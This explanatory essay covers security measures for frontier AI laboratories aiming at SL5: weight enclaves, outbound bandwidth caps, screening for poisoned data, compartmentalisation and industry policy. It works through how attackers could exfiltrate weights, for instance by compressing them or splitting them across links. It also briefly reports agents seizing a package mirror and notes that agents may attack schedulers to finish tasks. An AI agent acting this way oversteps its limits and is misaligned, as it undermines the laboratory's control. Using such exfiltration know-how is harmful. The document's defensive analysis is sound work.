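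The staffing rules may be an even bigger burden. The draft has five clearance levels, and only people with the highest, which is meant for those who look after weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Taken literally, this means a researcher with a lower clearance needs an escort all day, even if she only trains toy models in the wider zone. If 500 researchers work in rooms of ten, and two fully cleared people can watch each room, the laboratory needs 100 fully cleared people. This fits badly with the draft's aim of rapid prototyping in the wider zone, and a later version will probably have to relax the rule.

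### One experiment, from the wider zone to an enclave

Suppose the researcher with the arithmetic experiment works under these rules. She leaves her phone outside and sits down at a wired workstation. If the internal package mirror already has her grading tool, she can install it immediately. Otherwise she has to wait for someone to bring it across the air gap.

She writes her sixty lines and trains a small model in a confined virtual machine. Nobody has to approve the run. Forty minutes later she has an error curve, so she changes three lines and starts again. So far, her work goes about as fast as it would on an ordinary cluster.

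After a dozen runs, sorting the examples from easy to hard seems to help, and she wants to fine-tune the laboratory's best model in the same way. Her script must be tested and signed before it can enter the enclave. The draft doesn't set a time limit for this, but it calls for testing thorough enough to resist state attackers. The enclave then checks the signature and runs the job. The new weights stay inside, while the error curve, test scores and logs come out, perhaps five megabytes in all.

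If a researcher's script crashes because she mistyped a file name, she has to correct it and get it tested and signed again. If each round takes a day and she needs three rounds, she spends three days on mistakes she could have fixed in an hour in a notebook.

She could avoid many of these rounds by first doing a trial run in the wider zone on a dummy model with the same structure as the real one but random weights. Most crashes would show up there, and the random weights would be of little use to a thief. The laboratory could also sign one general fine-tuning program that reads the order of the examples from a settings file. She could then try ten different orders with the same signed program, as long as the reviewers had checked that no settings could make it do something dangerous.

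### Illustration: copying a model through a narrow link

The enclave still needs to send some results out, and an attacker could use the same link to steal weights. The draft therefore requires hardware that limits how much data can leave each second. If ordinary software set the limit, an intruder with root access might be able to raise it.

This works because models are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The time to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the link. An attacker who can run code in the enclave might first compress the weights to half a byte each, which usually makes the model somewhat worse but leaves it useful.

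| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 gigabytes per second | 200 seconds | 50 seconds |

At 10 gigabytes per second, the theft would finish before anyone read the alert. At 1 megabyte per second, the security team would have days or weeks to notice unusual traffic. An attacker who used only a tenth of that slower link's capacity, to blend in with normal traffic, would need 231 days to make a full copy, and the laboratory might have a better model by then.

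The limit has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes. If ten enclaves hold copies of the same model and each has its own 1-megabyte link, an attacker who controls all ten can send a different tenth of the model through each and extract all of it in 2.3 days. Smaller models take less time to extract. According to the draft, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the results that need to leave.

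A limit of 1 megabyte per second is plenty for the error curves and test scores most researchers need. It allows 86 gigabytes a day, or about 170 megabytes each for 500 researchers.

The link also has plenty of bandwidth for text. At about four bytes per token, a model could send out more than 20 billion tokens a day, which a thief could use to train a similar model in a process called distillation. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the things to protect. They suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending only combined results. Both measures also save bandwidth, but a researcher who wants to know why the model made a mistake may need the removed reasoning.

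### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has said more than most companies about limits of this kind. In May 2025, it reported "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments that hold its model weights. It expected to lower them until an attacker could hardly copy a model unnoticed. Work on the limits was immediately useful because the company had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also said its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

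By February 2026, when Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the limits were one of several protections, along with a second person's approval for access to weights and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. The company said the limits made stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It also said that stopping state attackers with new methods would take more investment than it had made so far.

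Anthropic then made security a company-wide priority. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the effort began in early April and took precedence over research where necessary. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training to help. This reduced the time available for research, but the company did not say by how much.

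A full air gap has come more slowly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had put less work into the corresponding physical security.

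The October update doesn't include the results of those tests or the outbound speed limits. Publishing the exact limits might help an attacker, but publishing the loss of productivity would help other laboratories a good deal. It would probably be the first measurement of a loss that experts have so far had to guess.

Bandwidth limits don't stop people from using a model without permission. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group could use the model without copying any weights, because a conversation transfers very little data.

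### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, is poorly suited to an enclave. A researcher might give the model a question, look at which parts become active, switch one of them off and ask again. Each step depends on the last, and she would normally do this in a notebook.

She can't take the data outside and study it there either. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 16,384 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes each. That is about 3.3 megabytes per token. A small study that recorded a million tokens would produce 3.3 terabytes, which is more than the weights and would take 38 days to send at 1 megabyte per second.

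The laboratory could instead sign a set of standard tools, such as one that switches off a chosen part of the model and returns the new answer. The researcher could then combine these tools in any order without waiting for another signature. This would probably cover a lot of routine work, but not inventing new tools.

An attacker can combine harmless operations from signed tools into a harmful one. For example, a tool might return a single weight so that researchers can check a calculation. By calling it a trillion times, an attacker could copy a model with a trillion weights. The outbound limit would slow this, but the laboratory would also want to check sequences of operations. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such checks are feasible for interpretability, fine-tuning and ordinary training.

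Fine-tuning is easier to accommodate. It needs direct access to the weights, but many projects run the same program on different examples. Someone developing a new fine-tuning method would lose more time because they keep changing the program.

Researchers can do some of this work on smaller models outside the enclave, and the draft permits that for lower-risk models. But a behaviour may appear only in the largest model.

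### Training across several sites

Each enclave must be inside a single building or facility, and enclaves can't connect to each other directly. This makes it difficult for a laboratory to train one model at two sites.

In a simple version of such training, each site works through different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine these corrections, called gradients, before the next step. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every site sends 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, the connection has to carry 200 gigabytes per second, 200,000 times the limit of 1 megabyte per second.

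Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The average speed can still be high, at about 93 megabytes per second if a courier delivers 2 terabytes in six hours. But during each six-hour exchange, the sites either wait or carry on with different versions of the model.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that the sites could exchange gradients once a day during reinforcement learning. At ten seconds a step, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the two versions might drift too far apart to combine well. According to the draft, training across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule.

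Encrypted network links would avoid the problem if they were safe enough. The draft already allows such links between sites in the wider zone, provided each connection has at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. It leaves open whether even several devices in a row would stop a top state attacker, and calls for evidence. Until someone settles this, a laboratory planning for SL5 has a good reason to build one very large site instead of several smaller ones.

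### What still has to come in

An air gap mainly stops information from leaving. Researchers still need to bring in new packages, training data and drivers, and any of these can carry an attack.

The draft requires all outside data to wait in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools check the data for malicious code and for text or images designed to manipulate an AI model. One example is poisoned training data, which might teach a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. Anything the tools flag goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.

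The human workload depends on how many files the tools flag. Suppose a laboratory brings in 10 million documents a day and the tools flag one in 1,000. Checking those 10,000 documents at two minutes each would take 333 hours a day, enough work for about 42 full-time reviewers. Reviewing a 5% sample would take only about two people, but the other 95% of flagged documents would either stay in quarantine or be admitted on the basis of automated checks alone.

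The tools will also miss some attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods can't reliably detect attacks by sophisticated opponents. They require laboratories to invest in better detection, but acknowledge that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

The air gap still limits the harm from an ordinary malicious package. On an air-gapped network, the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 could have collected the same passwords but would have had nowhere to send them. Malware that damages files or quietly spoils a training run doesn't need to send anything out, so the air gap helps less against sabotage.

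With this protection, researchers have to wait for packages to be screened as well as transferred. A daily batch of popular packages would spare most of them the wait, but a researcher who needs an obscure grading tool would still have to wait.

### Why ideas are harder to protect

An outbound limit can't protect anything as small as the researcher's sixty lines, which take up about 2.4 kilobytes. At 1 megabyte per second, they could leave an enclave in 2.4 milliseconds, while copying out the full model would take 23 days.

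She writes her sixty lines in the wider zone, not in an enclave. The air gap there protects the file as long as it stays on the network, but she still remembers what she wrote when she goes home.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways an attacker could obtain research methods, many of which don't involve breaking into a computer. The experts they consulted thought that approaches through people were highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees can also give away a method by accident in a conference talk or a casual conversation. Attackers also target internal discussions. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

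The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person know only part of the whole. Suppose 500 people know a complete training recipe, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 39%. If the laboratory divides the recipe into ten parts and tells each part to a different group of 50 people, the chance that a given part leaks is about 5%. The chance that something leaks is still about 39%, but a leak usually exposes only a tenth of the recipe.

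Dividing the recipe this way also cuts researchers off from other teams' results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the two highest levels, security will conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights, because restrictions on ideas have to cover people, documents and conversations. A company can secure a model's weights without changing how all its employees talk to each other.

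A laboratory doesn't have to protect its model weights and its methods equally. In the study's example, a company aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. This may be a sensible compromise, although a thief who gets the weights can also learn some of the methods from them.

### How supercomputing centres run strangers' code

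Scientific supercomputing centres have dealt with part of this problem for decades. Physicists, biologists and engineers from many institutions write their own programs and submit them to the centres' shared machines. The operators can't read all of this code, and mostly don't try to.

Computing centres limit where users' programs can run. NIST's 2024 guide divides a centre into four zones. Users log in and move files through an access zone. Their programs run in a high-performance computing zone, and their data is in a storage zone. A management zone contains the systems that control the rest, including the scheduler, and only administrators should be able to enter it. A badly written or malicious program can then ruin its owner's results without taking over the scheduler.

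An AI laboratory can copy this directly. When OpenAI's agents took over its package mirror in 2026, they used a support service that untrusted code could reach. A laboratory can apply the same principle by treating such services as part of the management zone and giving jobs only narrow access to them.

However, NIST's zones separate types of work, not levels of secrecy. A climate scientist's files matter mainly to her own group, so giving each group its own folder can be enough. Many scientists also plan to publish their results, so an early leak may do them little harm. In an AI laboratory, hundreds of people may need the same unreleased model, and that one file may be worth more than everything else on the cluster.

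The users are different too. A scientist usually wants her simulation to finish and has no interest in attacking the scheduler, but an AI agent may attack it if that looks like the quickest way to complete a task. A thousand copies of the agent may also try at once.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer comparison for SL5. They run classified simulations on separate supercomputers cut off from open networks, which shows that people can do demanding computational research behind an air gap. But the government vets their staff, who expect these restrictions when they take the job. An AI company would have to impose them on researchers who joined under much looser rules and could leave for a competitor.

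### Should laboratories prepare for SL5 now?

Those who want to prepare now mostly argue that waiting would leave too little time. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. It calls for companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A company can't do that if it still has to build shielded rooms or persuade a chip maker to add security features, both of which take years. Nevo wants a national effort for similar reasons, and also expects AI to make weaker attackers more dangerous.

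Preparing for SL5 can be worthwhile even if a laboratory thinks it will probably never need it. Suppose preparation costs $300 million, and a laboratory that suddenly needed SL5 without having prepared would have to stop its most sensitive work for an extra 18 months, losing $2 billion a year. Preparation would then save $3 billion if the need arose, so it would pay for itself on average if the chance of needing SL5 were above 10%.

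Building an air gap takes staff time as well as money. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the deadline for its air-gap prototype by four and a half months so that the same people could work on ordinary security improvements, which it judged would do more good. This is a strong argument for a laboratory that hasn't yet fixed its basic weaknesses, because shielding a room against radio signals achieves little if an old password still opens the storage system.

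Fear of losing to competitors is a better argument against a company switching to SL5 on its own than against preparing for the switch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

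Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic still has to match them. Both conditions require knowing what rivals are doing in secret, which a company rarely will. The promises may therefore never take effect unless governments or outside auditors can provide that information.

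Some sceptics think that even SL5 would fail against a top state attacker. The draft gives them some support, since it says that a private company can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government and that screening can't reliably catch sophisticated attacks hidden in data. A spy who passes the vetting could become one of the people who approve access. Other sceptics expect companies to reject the strictest measures, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The draft leaves room for this by letting a company's own security chief certify its buildings.

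These are good reasons to doubt that SL5 would make theft impossible, but weaker reasons not to attempt it, because an attack that needs a recruited insider and months of patience is harder to repeat than one that needs a stolen password. Many of the same measures would also contain a laboratory's own AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues expect this overlap to be large, though their first draft includes no protections designed specifically for agents.

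### Which rules cover models that stay inside?

A laboratory may do research with its best model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Rules that apply only at release would not cover the model while it is on a research cluster.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly covers this period. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect their most capable models throughout their life cycle, including through specific measures for unreleased weights. But the code exists to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The code therefore probably covers a model on its way to release better than one a company keeps for its own research.

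Company policies vary. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development, but only for models at its highest level of danger. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

Anthropic's policy covers some internal models in risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. A report must include any internal model in use that poses significantly greater risks from automated research or high-stakes misbehaviour than the models in earlier reports. This includes, at least, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company determines between reports that a model meets these criteria, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

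The rule has already had some effect. The August 2026 report disclosed an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plan to release the model, so outsiders might not have known about it without the report.

A risk report must describe how Anthropic protects the model, but the policy doesn't require a weight enclave or any other specific design. Anthropic also decides for itself whether an internal model is risky enough to include. An outside reviewer must check the report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic must also arrange an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. These requirements rightly exclude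 toy models. They might also exclude an ordinary research checkpoint that is no more dangerous than the last released model, even though it would still be worth stealing.
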